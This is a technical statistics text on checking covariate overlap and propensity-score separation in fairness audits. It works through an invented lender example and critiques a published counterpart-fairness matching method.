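The overlap coefficient is the area that the two groups' score distributions have in common. Writing f₁(s) and f₀(s) for the share of each group with score s,

φ = Σ min[f₁(s), f₀(s)],

with an integral in place of the sum when scores are continuous. For the lender this is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.11. To see what it means, shrink both groups to 100 people. Group 1 then has 90 people in the low band, 9 in the middle and 1 in the high, and group 0 has 1, 9 and 90. The auditor can pair off 11 people from each side before running out. Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Sample size and power calculations for causal inference with time-to-event outcomes*, suggest calling overlap good from 0.75, moderate from 0.65, poor from 0.50 and very poor below that. These are rules of thumb, but the lender isn't near any of the boundaries.

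Total variation distance contains the same information. Its formula is

TV = ½ Σ |f₁(s) − f₀(s)|,

and it always equals 1 − φ, as *An Upper Bound for the Distribution Overlap Index and Its Applications* (2022) notes. The lender's value of 0.89 is the largest difference between the groups in the share of people falling in any set of scores. Here that set is the low band, which holds 90% of group 1 and 1% of group 0. Of the two versions, the overlap coefficient is probably the better one to put in front of a lender's managers. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), which deals with credit scoring, recommends it for finance because people with no technical training can understand it.

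With continuous scores, the analyst can estimate φ by averaging

min[e(x)/π, (1 − e(x))/(1 − π)]

over everyone in the sample. Dividing by π and 1 − π removes the effect of the base rate. Unlike the AUC, this estimate needs scores that are right as probabilities as well as in the right order. *How to select predictive models for causal inference?* (2023), which estimates total variation distance from fitted scores, found that good calibration was crucial.

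Readers also need to check which measure a study means by "overlap coefficient". *Sample size and power calculations for causal inference of observational studies* (2025) uses the term for the Bhattacharyya coefficient, Σ √[f₁(s) f₀(s)], which is 0.28 for the lender. Yang and colleagues replaced it with the common area because its values in practice cluster between 0.8 and 1, which makes them hard to interpret.

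For example, if two normal distributions have the same standard deviation and means d standard deviations apart, the AUC is Φ(d/√2) and the overlap coefficient is 2Φ(−d/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

| Distance d | AUC | Overlap coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

By either measure, the lender's groups resemble a pair just over 3 standard deviations apart. The AUC is close to its maximum at this end of the table, so it rises by only 0.06 between the last two rows, while the common area falls by more than half.

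Both measures depend on proportions within each group, not on the number of applicants. Suppose the lender had only 100 applicants from group 1, with the same mix of incomes, and still had 8,000 from group 0. The AUC would still be 0.985 and the overlap coefficient 0.11, but the 90 low-income applicants in group 1 would have 80 potential counterparts in group 0, enough for a reasonable comparison. The auditor has to look at the weights to find out how much usable data there is.

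### Largest weights and effective sample size

When the analyst makes group 0 resemble group 1, the 80 low-income applicants with weights of 22.5 are 1% of group 0 but carry 90% of the total weight. The largest weights are worth listing along with their share of the total, since a large weight is harmless if everyone in the group has one. In the base-rate example, each member of group 1 gets a weight of 50 in an average over everyone, so no member of the group counts more than another.

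The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision as the weighted sample:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

In group 0, the weights sum to 2,000 and their squares sum to 40,545, so the effective sample size is 4,000,000 / 40,545, or about 99. For this comparison, the lender's 8,000 applicants in group 0 give about as much precision as 99 equally weighted applicants would. Yang and colleagues call the ratio of actual to effective sample size, here 81, the design effect, following the survey statistician Leslie Kish. It differs greatly between target populations.

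| Target population | 2,000 in group 1 are worth | 8,000 in group 0 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2,000 | 99 |
| Group 0 | 25 | 8,000 |
| Everyone | 38 | 1,903 |
| People who could be in either group | 418 | 566 |

An effective sample of 99 leaves a lot of uncertainty. The gap averaged over group 1 is 9.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 19 points. So even with 10,000 loan applications, the audit can't rule out that group 1 applicants do as well on average as group 0 applicants with the same incomes.

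Samples with the same AUC can have different effective sample sizes. For the pairs of normal distributions in the table above, the large-sample formula for weighting one to resemble the other divides the sample size by exp(d²). A group of 8,000 would have an effective sample size of about 2,900 at a distance of 1, about 150 at a distance of 2 and about 1 at a distance of 3. The lender's effective sample size is larger than that last figure because no weight in group 0 exceeds 22.5, while weights in the normal case have no upper limit. Yang and colleagues find a related threshold for averages over everyone, assuming scores follow a beta distribution. If group 1 is 20% of the sample, the overlap coefficient must exceed 0.59. Otherwise, the variance of the weights is infinite and the usual formulas for precision fail.

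Effective sample size can also be seriously misleading, because it can rise when overlap gets worse. In the variant of the lender example, removing the 80 low-income applicants from group 0 removes the largest weights, so the group's effective sample size rises from 99 to 888, even though 90% of group 1 has lost every counterpart. The other measures barely change, with the AUC going from 0.985 to 0.990 and the overlap coefficient from 0.11 to 0.10. Summing the weights in group 0 is a simple way to detect the problem. The total should be roughly the number of people in group 1, but in the variant it is 200, and group 1 has 2,000 members.

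### Gaps that the score can hide

If the analyst knew the true propensity scores, they could see every gap in the covariates, because any profile found in only one group would have a score of exactly 0 or 1. But a fitted model pools information across profiles, so it can give a score well away from 0 and 1 to people who have no counterparts in the other group. The following 640 applicants are a separate invented example.

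| Housing and work | Group 1 | Group 0 | Actual share in group 1 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renter, salaried | 40 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Renter, self-employed | 130 | 70 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Owner, salaried | 30 | 170 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Owner, self-employed | 120 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The fitted scores come from a logistic regression with one effect for housing and one for work. The histogram would show both groups at every score, with 160 people from group 1 and 80 from group 0 at 0.50. But all 40 salaried renters belong to group 1, and everyone from group 0 with the same score as them is a self-employed homeowner.

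Karim examines a plot of estimated scores from a US health survey. The scores run from 0.044 to 0.759, and both groups appear throughout that range. Karim calls this "reassuring rather than conclusive" because a one-dimensional plot can't show that every region of the covariates contains both groups. In the housing example, the analyst could fix the model by adding a term for the combination of housing and work. But with twenty covariates there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and few analysts would include terms for them all.

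### Finding the people who lack counterparts

Even an accurate score gives an auditor only a list of individuals, but the auditor usually needs a description such as "low-income applicants". Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) make this argument for Positivity Regression Trees (PoRT) in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*. A regression tree splits a sample in two by the value of a covariate, then splits each part again, choosing the splits that best predict an outcome. In PoRT the outcome is group membership, and the tree doesn't have to assume that the covariates act separately.

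The method first grows one tree for each covariate. It flags any branch that holds at least a fraction α of the sample and in which one group's share is below a cutoff β. It then sets aside the covariates that produced a flag, so that it does not report the same gap repeatedly, and grows trees on pairs of the remaining ones. The analyst can continue to triples. In the housing example, no single covariate gives an extreme share, but the tree on housing and work flags salaried renters, who make up 6% of the sample.

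The choice of cutoff matters a great deal. Chatton and colleagues use a bound that shrinks as the sample grows,

β = 5 / (√n × ln n),

which other researchers had proposed for limiting extreme weights. For the lender's 10,000 applicants it comes to 0.54%. Group 0 makes up 4.3% of the low band, so PoRT would pass the band where 90% of group 1 is found. It would flag the high band, where group 1's share is 0.28%, although an average over group 1 hardly depends on that band. A cutoff of 5% would flag both. The bound is sensible for detecting cells that are nearly empty, but an auditor interested in group 1 should also look at where group 1's members are.

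Analysts also have to judge why a subgroup was flagged. Chatton and colleagues applied PoRT to a survey of university students. Among the 1,175 who had experienced violence as children, it flagged thirteen subgroups with almost no highly religious members. One consisted of 57 students whose parents' education fell within certain ranges, and 2% of them were highly religious, just under the 2.1% cutoff. The researchers attributed such gaps to chance, because parents' education does not prevent anyone from being religious.

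In *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing*, Wolf, Shabat and Shteingart (2021) divide the histogram of scores into 100 bins, find the bins that contain only one group, and test whether chance could explain the other group's absence, correcting for multiple tests. A decision tree then turns the flagged bins into plain sentences about covariates. They tested the method on a software company's email records. From the group that had received an email, they deleted customers whose profiles were 1,500 to 1,800 days old and whose last email had come less than 50 days earlier, and the method recovered that rule. But because the method relies on fitted scores, it would miss the salaried renters if the score model did.

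OverRule describes the people who do have counterparts. Oberst, Johansson and colleagues designed it to produce something like the eligibility criteria of a clinical trial, and they mention comparisons between protected groups as one possible use (*Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*, 2020). "Support rules" first exclude combinations of characteristics that hardly anyone in the data has, and "overlap rules" then select the remaining people whose estimated probability of belonging to each group is high enough. The support rules are necessary because a model will give a score to any combination, including ones absent from its training data. When Oberst and colleagues looked for overlap between two species of iris, another method without support rules included flowers of a third species in the region of overlap.

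OverRule was also tested on well-known data from a US job-training trial, to which economists had added people from outside the trial. The two groups differed so much that a logistic regression could tell them apart with 96% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on the two groups. OverRule described the region of overlap with three alternatives: people aged 27 or under with no degree, unmarried Black people, and unmarried people who had earned at most $10,000 in 1975. Anyone who fit at least one of these descriptions counted as having counterparts in the other group, unless a support rule excluded them. This short description was easier to read than the regression but less accurate, identifying the trial's participants with 88% balanced accuracy.

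In another test, two surgeons and a medical student reviewed OverRule's description of the surgical patients who might receive either high or low doses of opioids. Most of it matched their expectations, but one rule puzzled them because it divided heart patients by whether they had also had urinary surgery. The rule arose partly because hospitals bill catheters as urinary procedures. An auditor could likewise use rules to find a record-keeping quirk that separates two groups, which would be very hard to spot in a histogram. However, the reviewers struggled with a version that described the people without overlap, because it contained so many double negatives.

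### O-values

A plot of estimated scores has two weaknesses that its appearance does not reveal. The score model may be wrong, and the most extreme scores in a sample can be a poor guide to the most extreme ones in the population. Lei, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies*, address both with a statistic that they call an O-value. It concerns the largest number O* for which

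O* ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − O*

throughout the population. For the lender, O* is 0.0028, from the high band. An O-value is an upper confidence limit for O*. If it is 0.01 at the 95% level, the analyst has good evidence that some people's true scores are within 0.01 of 0 or 1.

To calculate one, the analyst fits a score on a random half of the data, then measures on the other half how different the two groups' scores are, making an allowance for chance. A large difference is possible only if O* is small. With the AUC as the measure of difference, the relation is

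O* ≤ ½ − πc|1 − 2·AUC| − √[(1 − 2π)²/4 + (πc|1 − 2·AUC|)²], where c = 1 − π.

With the lender's AUC of 0.985 and group 1's share of 0.20, the limit is 0.007, before any allowance for chance. We can therefore tell from the AUC alone that some applicants' scores lie within 0.007 of 0 or 1.

The limit holds even if the fitted score is bad. Grouping people by a poor score averages their true probabilities together, as dropping a covariate does, which can only pull the extremes toward the middle and make the O-value too large. A large O-value is therefore not evidence of good overlap, because the score may be poor or the people who lack counterparts may be too few to detect.

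Lei and colleagues calculated O-values for several versions of the job-training data, each comparing the same 185 trainees with a different group. The O-value was 0.0026 against 15,992 people from a national survey, and 0.4831 against the 260 people whom the trial had randomly assigned to no training. The survey O-value is low partly because of the base rate, since O* cannot exceed the smaller group's share of the sample, and the 185 trainees are only 1.1% of 16,177 people. But 0.0026 is less than a quarter of that maximum. Lei and colleagues therefore divide by the smaller group's share before interpreting the result, and estimate that poor overlap reduces efficiency by 77% or more in the survey comparison and by zero in the randomized one.

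An O-value doesn't measure how many people are affected. Its target is the same whether everyone's score is at the extremes or only 1% of people's scores are, so it can only supplement the histogram.

*Testing Limited Overlap* (Ma, Sasaki and Wang, 2022) tests the null hypothesis that scores get so close to zero that the average of 1/e(x) is infinite, in which case ordinary confidence intervals for weighted averages are unreliable. The test uses only the few smallest scores. Unlike an O-value, which can establish that overlap is bad, this test can establish that overlap is tolerable, by rejecting the null hypothesis. It needs a more accurate score model, though, because even the smallest scores must be accurate in proportion to their size, which is hard to achieve where one group has hardly any members.

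### Why many covariates separate the groups

Small differences on many covariates can add up to a large separation between groups, even when no single covariate is close to being a proxy for group membership. Suppose the groups differ by 0.2 standard deviations on each covariate, and the covariates are normal and independent within each group. The best combination of 25 covariates then puts the groups 0.2 × √25 = 1 standard deviation apart, which gives an AUC of 0.76. With 100 covariates the distance is 2 standard deviations and the AUC is 0.92, and with 225 the distance is 3 and the AUC is 0.98.

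D'Amour and colleagues proved a general version of this. They study strict overlap, the condition that every score lies between some fixed η and 1 − η. If the two groups are equal in size, and the p covariates are uncorrelated within each group and have a variance of 1, strict overlap implies that

average difference in means ≤ √[1/(η(1 − η)) − 4] / √p.

With η at 0.1, every propensity score must lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The average difference between the groups can then be at most 0.84 standard deviations for 10 covariates, 0.27 for 100 and 0.08 for 1,000. Each covariate that differs between the groups adds evidence about which group a person belongs to. Limiting the score limits the total evidence, so the average difference has to shrink as the number of covariates grows. If the covariates are normally distributed, any difference in means, even on one covariate, violates this requirement,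 because a sufficiently extreme value always puts the score outside the allowed range.

However, the limit need not tighten when the covariates are strongly correlated, because they largely repeat one another and a thousand of them may carry little more evidence than a few. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) still describes near balance in the means as a strong requirement for studies with many covariates.

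This matters most in practice for text and images. Suppose the lender asks applicants for a written statement, and an analyst who wants to hold its content equal uses a language model to turn each statement into 900 numbers. If the group means differ by only 0.1 standard deviations on each number, and the numbers are normally distributed and independent within each group, the distance between the groups is 0.1 × √900 = 3. The groups would then be about as separate as the lender's are by income, even if no applicant mentioned their group. The numbers from real statements are correlated, which could make the distance smaller or larger. Photographs are likely to leave even less overlap, since they may show an applicant's apparent sex or skin color directly.

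D'Amour and colleagues also connect overlap to how accurately any classifier can predict people's groups. Under strict overlap, no classifier can be right more than 1 − η of the time. It follows that if the best possible classifier has an error rate of r, the share of people with scores between η and 1 − η is at most r/η. At the lender, the best classifier predicts group 1 for applicants with low incomes and group 0 for the rest, and it is wrong for 280 of the 10,000 applicants. With η at 0.1, at most 28% of applicants could therefore have scores between 0.1 and 0.9, and the actual figure is 9%. If a classifier could predict the group from written statements with 99% accuracy, at most 10% of applicants could have scores in that range.

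Medical studies can sometimes keep overlap despite having many covariates, because treatment depends on only a few facts. If a doctor prescribes a drug based only on age and blood pressure, further measurements can't make the prescription more predictable once those two are known. D'Amour and colleagues show that if the groups overlap on the facts treatment depends on, they overlap on all the covariates. It is much less natural to assume that a few covariates contain all the information about a person's race or sex. Nobody assigns people to these groups based on their covariates. Instead, membership can affect schooling, work, housing and language, and each of these may then provide separate evidence of membership.

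## Checking whether the separation is real

If a histogram of propensity scores shows group 1 piled up at one end and group 0 at the other, the groups may have little in common. The same pattern can also appear when the analyst fits a flexible model to people's group labels and then uses it to score the same people. If the separation comes from this overfitting, the auditor should fix the model and continue the comparison, but if it is real, a better model will not help.

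### How a model can separate identical groups

Suppose the lender still has 2,000 applicants in group 1 and 8,000 in group 0, but income and every other covariate have the same distribution in both groups. Everyone's true propensity score is then 0.20. Suppose also that the lender records incomes to the cent, so no two applicants have the same profile.

A nearest-neighbor model predicts an applicant's group by copying the group of the most similar applicant in the training data. If the analyst tests the model on the training data, each applicant is their own nearest neighbor, so every prediction is right, even though the model's predictions for new applicants are no better than guesses.

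A random forest can do nearly the same thing less obviously. It averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training data. A sample as large as the data includes any given applicant with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 0.632. If the analyst lets the trees grow until every branch ends in people from a single group, each tree whose sample included the applicant will predict their group correctly. The other 36.8% of trees can only go by similar applicants, and they predict group 1 a fifth of the time. The average scores are therefore

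group 1: 0.632 + 0.368 × 0.20 = 0.71

group 0: 0.368 × 0.20 = 0.07.

With a hundred or more trees, few scores are far from these averages, so the histogram shows two separate clusters. The AUC is close to 1 and the overlap coefficient is close to 0, even though every applicant has many counterparts in the other group. Lei and colleagues' O-value would avoid this error because they fit the score on one half of the data and measure the separation on the other.

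Even logistic regression can memorize which group each person belongs to if it has enough covariates. Here a language model produced 900 numbers from each applicant's written statement, and some weighted sum of those numbers will perfectly separate almost any two groups of applicants who total 900 or fewer. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that if a coin flip decides each person's group, the chance of perfect separation is still about one half when there are twice as many people as covariates, which here is about 1,800 people.

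### Five checks

The most useful check is to score people the model was not fitted to. The analyst splits the sample into five parts, fits the model on four, scores the fifth, and rotates until everyone has a held-out score. With a random forest, the analyst can instead score each person using only the trees whose samples left that person out, and average the results. In the example with identical groups, both groups' held-out scores would average 0.20 and the AUC would be about 0.5. At the real lender, leaving out a fifth of the applicants hardly changes the shares in each income band, so the AUC would stay near 0.985. If people have several records, each person's records should stay in the same part, or the copies in the training data will reveal the person's group. The analyst should also use the held-out scores for the matching or weighting that follows. FairMatch, a matching method from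 *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025), makes this easier because it takes training and test data separately and pairs people only within the test set.

The next step is to check calibration on the held-out scores. Among people with scores near 0.30, about 30% should belong to group 1. In the example with identical groups, a forest would still give some applicants held-out scores of 0.10 and others 0.35, but a fifth of the applicants at every score would belong to group 1. Extreme scores need the most care. If 1,000 people have scores near 0.999, about one should belong to group 0. If ten do, the true odds are 99 to 1 instead of 999 to 1, and a weight based on the fitted odds is about ten times too large.

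Balanced class weights, a common software option, also distort calibration. They make the two groups count equally in the fitting, which multiplies the odds of belonging to group 1 by (1 − π)/π. At the lender this factor is 4, so the middle band's score would rise from 0.20 to 0.50. The order of the scores and the AUC stay the same, but the analyst has to divide the odds by 4 before converting them to probabilities.

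Then the analyst can shuffle the group labels at random and refit. Shuffling keeps the covariates and the group sizes but breaks any link between the covariates and the labels, so any remaining separation comes from the fitting procedure. If the training AUC is 1.00 with both the real and the shuffled labels, it is not evidence of separation. The analyst can also test whether the covariates predict group at all by comparing the held-out AUC with its values over many shuffles. In a large sample, though, the analyst can learn little about overlap from a significant result. With the lender's group sizes, an AUC of 0.52 would be almost three standard errors above 0.5, but two groups that differed so little would overlap almost completely.

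| Data and model | Training AUC | Held-out AUC | Training AUC after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender, counting by income band | 0.985 | About 0.985 | About 0.5 |
| Identical groups, forest of fully grown trees | About 1 | About 0.5 | About 1 |
| The lender with incomes to the cent, same forest | About 1 | High | About 1 |

The last row shows why a failed shuffling test doesn't settle the matter. The forest memorizes, but the groups really do differ.

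Comparing the forest with a simpler model, such as a logistic regression with one effect per covariate, helps explain a held-out result. If both models have a held-out AUC of 0.65, the forest's near-perfect training score came from memorizing the training data. If the forest reaches 0.95 on held-out people and the regression stays at 0.65, the groups differ in combinations of covariates that the regression cannot represent, like the salaried renters in the housing example.

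Finally, the analyst should look for identifiers and proxies among the covariates, remove them, and refit. File numbers, application dates and survey weights are typical identifiers. A model can use an arbitrary file number only to memorize applicants, so the separation it produces disappears in held-out scoring. Other columns predict group even for new people, but only because of how the records were kept. Suppose the lender merged two databases, one mainly of group 1 applicants with incomes rounded to the nearest hundred, and one mainly of group 0 applicants with exact incomes. The last two digits would then predict group very well, although no loan officer would treat $30,000 and $30,012 differently. Rounding every income to the nearest hundred would restore the overlap. Proxies such as "husband" also predict group for held-out people, and whether to drop them depends on the fairness question.

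### Counterpart fairness

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Counterpart Fairness*, proposed judging predictive models only on pairs of similar people from different groups. Their measure, CFair, takes a standard fairness gap, such as the difference between two groups' average predictions, and calculates it on the matched pairs. They tried it on four datasets:

- MIMIC, intensive care records from a Boston hospital, with 990 Black and 9,254 White sepsis patients
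- COMPAS, criminal justice records of 5,153 Black and 3,579 White people, used to predict re-arrest
- the Adult census data, with 4,685 Black and 41,762 White people
- the German credit data, where the groups are women and men

In the first of the two matching steps, a person from the larger group becomes a candidate match for a person from the smaller group if their propensity scores differ by less than a threshold. Wang and colleagues set this threshold at the 90th percentile of the score differences between randomly chosen members of the smaller group, which can be very permissive. At the lender, that percentile is 0.757, the entire distance between the low and middle income bands. A later version of the paper takes the 90th percentile over "all possible pairs". If that means cross-group pairs, the threshold would admit nine in ten of them.

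The method therefore relies heavily on the other step, which compares the covariates directly. Wang and colleagues measure the dissimilarity of two candidates x and x′ by

s(x, x′) = (x − x′)ᵀ W (x − x′),

where the matrix W sets how much each covariate counts. They start from a standard choice of W (the inverse of the covariance matrix), adjust it to make candidate matches more similar on average, and then pick one-to-one pairs greedily. As written, the quantity they minimize would be lowest if W were zero and all differences counted for nothing, so the method depends on stopping early. They allow at most 100 small adjustments.

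### Perfect prediction in Adult and German credit

Wang and colleagues found no overlap between the groups' propensity scores in the Adult and German credit datasets. They concluded that the other variables could perfectly predict race in Adult and sex in German credit, and left both datasets out of the fairness analysis. Their evidence is the accuracy of the models that produced the propensity scores, measured by F1. A group's F1 combines the share of its members that the model identifies with the share of people assigned to the group who are actually members. An F1 of 1.00 means the model made no mistakes. The table reports macro F1, the average of the two groups' F1 scores.

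| Data and group variable | Logistic regression | AdaBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC, race | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Adult, race | Not reported | Not reported | 1.00 |
| German credit, sex | Not reported | Not reported | 1.00 |

(AdaBoost builds trees in sequence, each concentrating on the previous ones' mistakes. The paper prints 0.63 for logistic regression in MIMIC, but the two groups' scores of 0.75 and 0.26 average 0.51.)

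These results look a lot like memorization. For Adult and German credit, Wang and colleagues used forests of 100 trees with no depth limit and let them split groups as small as two people. Such a forest would get an F1 of 1.00 for both groups on its own training data, even if race had no connection to anything else in Adult. By the calculation above, if 10% of the people were Black, the average propensity scores would be 0.67 for Black people and 0.04 for White people. Scores would differ little among Black people, so the matching threshold would be far below the 0.63 gap between the averages, and nobody would have a match.

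The variables that contributed most to the predictions support the same conclusion. In Adult they were age, working hours, capital gains and "fnlwgt", a census sampling weight that gives the number of people each record represents. In German credit they were the amount and duration of the loan, age and job. Loan amounts and ages seem unlikely to distinguish women from men without a single error. But a tree can split a column with many distinct values in many places, which makes such columns well suited to isolating individuals. Wang and colleagues say that the list for Adult "matches the common sense", and for age and working hours it does. But the sampling weight was also among the top predictors of income, and there is no common-sense reason why it should be.

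COMPAS provides the most direct comparison because, on the same people, logistic regression predicts race with a macro F1 of 0.63 and a forest with no depth limit reaches 0.97. Guessing race by coin flip would give about 0.50. The forest made more mistakes in MIMIC, where its trees were limited to ten levels, as one would expect if depth allowed it to memorize.

Wang and colleagues describe five-fold cross-validation for the models that predict ventilation and re-arrest, but they do not say whether they computed the propensity scores on held-out data. The signs of memorization are not proof, because forests can find real combinations of variables that a logistic regression misses. The sampling weight could also carry information about race. According to the Adult dataset's documentation, the Census Bureau adjusted the weights to match population totals by race, age and sex, among other things.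 If the German analysis kept the combined column for personal status and sex, the data would allow perfect prediction of sex, but that column should then have topped the list of important variables.

Still, memorization seems the more likely explanation, especially for race in Adult. The dataset's well-known proxies, "husband" and "wife", reveal sex rather than race, and country of birth does not separate the races because most people of both races in the data were born in the United States. The Adult data are public, so an analyst could settle the question by computing a held-out AUC for race. The analyst would fit the same forest on four-fifths of the records, score the rest, and repeat both steps without the sampling weight. If the AUC were around 0.7, many Black people in Adult would have White counterparts, and a matched comparison would be possible. If it stayed near 1, the analyst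 would need to find the columns responsible.

Wang and colleagues still deserve credit for reporting no matched gap for the two of their four datasets that they believed contained no counterparts. They could easily have widened the threshold until some pairs appeared, and readers might well have expected a matched analysis of Adult, since others exist, including one by Khademi and colleagues in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019). Wang and colleagues also warn that CFair can lead to inappropriate conclusions when counterparts are scarce, and they advise checking whether the data or the matching method is at fault.

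### Whom an overfitted score matches

If an analyst goes ahead and matches on memorized scores, the pairs can be badly wrong. When the true propensity score varies from person to person, a forest of fully grown trees gives people in its training data a score of roughly

0.632 × Z + 0.368 × e(x),

where Z is 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 0.

| True score | Forest's score for a member of group 1 | Forest's score for a member of group 0 |
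|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.33 |

Two people from different groups who both have a true score of 0.5 are a good match, but their forest scores differ by 0.63. The closest scores across the groups, 0.67 and 0.33, belong to a member of group 1 who resembles most of group 0 and a member of group 0 who resembles most of group 1. Matching on the nearest score would therefore pair people who are as unlike each other as possible. At the lender, with incomes recorded to the cent, it would pair high-income applicants from group 1, 90% of whom get loans, with low-income applicants from group 0, 40% of whom do. Group 1 would appear to be favored by 50 percentage points, although it gets loans less often than group 0 in every income band.

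CFair has some protection against this, since it compares covariates after comparing scores. But it compares covariates only for pairs within the score threshold, so it cannot recover the best counterparts if memorization has pushed them past it.

No tree can separate people whose covariates are identical, so even when a forest memorizes its training data, people with a common profile keep a score that reflects the mix of groups at that profile. People with rare profiles get scores near 0 or 1. In COMPAS, an overfitted forest might therefore select sensible pairs, but mostly from people with common profiles, such as those with short criminal records. The gap between groups in these pairs would be accurate for those people but could differ a lot from the gap among everyone who has a counterpart.

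### The gaps on matched pairs

Wang and colleagues calculated the gaps between Black and White people in three measures: average prediction, true positive rate (how often the model is right about people with a given outcome), and precision (how often a given prediction is right).

| Data and gap | Everyone | Matched pairs | Unmatched people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC, average prediction | 0.035 | 0.058 | 0.048 |
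| MIMIC, true positive rate | 0.102 | 0.266 | 0.104 |
| MIMIC, precision | 0.158 | 0.477 | 0.185 |
| COMPAS, average prediction | 0.275 | 0.442 | 0.218 |
| COMPAS, true positive rate | 0.141 | 0.435 | 0.191 |
| COMPAS, precision | 0.086 | 0.366 | 0.085 |

Every gap is larger in the matched pairs than in the whole population. Wang and colleagues interpret the larger gaps as bias between similar people that the unmatched majority had diluted. They report p-values below 0.001 for the matched gaps.

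They show that this can happen using simulated data in which they know the true counterparts. They created 50 pairs, then added people without counterparts, 100 to the smaller group and 1,000 to the larger, and trained a classifier on everyone. The overall gap was 0.445, but the gap within the pairs was only 0.038. They then changed the decision threshold for the smaller group to even out the overall rates. The overall gap fell to 0.065, while the gap within the pairs rose to 0.708. Someone who checked only the overall gap would have missed that the change made the classifier treat similar people very differently.

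The results on real data are less convincing, partly because there are so few pairs. We can estimate how many from the reported accuracies, because overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies for matched and unmatched people, weighted by their numbers. In COMPAS, accuracy is 87.6% for matched White people, 67.2% for unmatched White people and 70.1% for all White people, so about one White person in seven has a match. The figures for Black people imply about one in nine, and both suggest roughly 500 pairs. The same calculation for MIMIC gives roughly 200 to 300 pairs, or about 50 in each of the five cross-validation folds.

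Small groups produce large gaps by chance. Wang and colleagues show in an appendix that because the gap is an absolute value, its average is above zero even for a perfectly fair model:

√(2/π) × σ × √(1/N₀ + 1/N₁),

where σ is the standard deviation of the predictions and N₀ and N₁ are the sizes of the groups. With 50 people on each side, this is about 2.7 times as large as for a full fold of 198 Black and 1,851 White patients. Pairing similar people should reduce the noise somewhat, but the increase in MIMIC, from 0.035 to 0.058, is only 1.7 times. The p-value doesn't help here, because it tests whether the matched gap differs from zero, not whether it is larger than the gap for everyone.

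Estimates are noisier for rare outcomes. Among matched Black patients who received supplemental oxygen, the model's true positive rate averaged 0.080 over the five folds, with a standard deviation of 0.160. The model would produce these figures if it identified 40% of these patients in one fold and none in the other four. This category contributes much of the 0.266 gap in MIMIC.

COMPAS has more pairs, but its results are hard to reconcile. The accuracies and true positive rates imply that the model predicted re-arrest for about 44% of Black people and 27% of White people before matching, and about 21% and 20% after. Matching therefore seems to remove nearly all of the difference in these rates, as one would expect when comparing people with similar records. Yet the reported gap in average predictions rises from 0.275 to 0.442. This gap is based on predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no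 predictions, so the model may have been much less confident about one group than the other. The measure may also add the differences for both outcomes, which would make the gap in the probability of re-arrest half the reported figure.

A model that gives similar people similar predictions must have a small matched gap when the pairs are close. Wang and colleagues prove that if a model's predictions change by at most L for each unit of distance between two people, and every pair is within distance δ, then the matched gap cannot exceed δL. A large gap on pairs that appear close means that the model uses group membership, that its predictions jump sharply between similar people, or that the pairs are less alike than they appear. In COMPAS, the remaining disparity is in the errors. Among matched people who were re-arrested, the model correctly predicted re-arrest for 70% of White people and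 27% of Black people. In the whole population the order is reversed, with 45% for White people and 59% for Black people. This reversal may be a real feature of people who have counterparts in the other group, but it could also come from the way an overfitted propensity score selected them. Repeating the matching with held-out scores would help distinguish these explanations.

### What each matching step contributes

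To see whether both steps are necessary, Wang and colleagues compared Black and White patients in MIMIC on 16 covariates. Before matching, 10 of them differed significantly between the groups. After matching on the propensity score alone, 5 did, including temperature and a measure of consciousness that had not differed significantly before. After both steps, none did.

The propensity score alone left five covariates unbalanced, which is another reason to doubt it, since a correct score balances covariates. With a calibrated, held-out score, the second step might have had less imbalance to correct. Some imbalance would remain with any score, however, because the threshold allows matches between people whose scores differ considerably.

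Counting significant differences exaggerates the improvement, because smaller groups make any difference harder to detect. With about 250 pairs, a difference has to be roughly 2.7 times as large as in the full sample to be significant. The sizes of the differences are better evidence. As a share of the overall average, the difference in age fell from 5.4% to 1.4%, and the difference in the number and severity of chronic illnesses fell from 6.8% to 0.9%. The differences in sex and in the use of kidney replacement therapy, which had been among the largest, disappeared. The difference in blood glucose grew from 0.6% to 1.2% but was still not significant.

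The same problem affects Wang and colleagues' test of looser matching. When they relaxed the requirement of one-to-one pairs, they found more counterparts but also more covariates with significant differences, and concluded that strict matching was necessary. Looser matches are probably less alike, but larger groups would also have produced more significant differences even if the matches were equally good. The standardized difference would separate the two explanations, because it does not grow with the number of people.

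## Why a comparison without counterparts is not identified

Suppose the auditor has confirmed that the separation is real and has good reason to hold income equal. In the variant of the lender example, 1,800 of group 1's 2,000 applicants have low incomes, and none of group 0's 7,920 do. Statistical software will still produce an adjusted gap from these files. But most of the calculation depends on the approval rate for low-income applicants in group 0, which was never observed, so the result depends on the value the analyst or the software substitutes for it.

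### The missing term

In symbols, the adjusted gap at group 1's incomes is

gap = Σ p₁(x) μ₀(x) − Σ p₁(x) μ₁(x).

Here p₁(x) is the share of group 1 with covariates x, and μ₀(x) and μ₁(x) are the two groups' approval rates at x. A positive gap means that group 1 does worse. The second sum is group 1's actual approval rate, 33.3%. The first sum requires an approval rate for group 0 at every income found in group 1, and in the variant there is none for the low band. If m stands for that rate, then

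gap = 0.90m + 0.09 × 65% + 0.01 × 92% − 33.3% = 0.90m − 26.5%.

The gap is positive if m is above 29.5% and negative if m is below that. So the auditor cannot even tell which group the lender favors without knowing how often the lender would approve low-income applicants from group 0.

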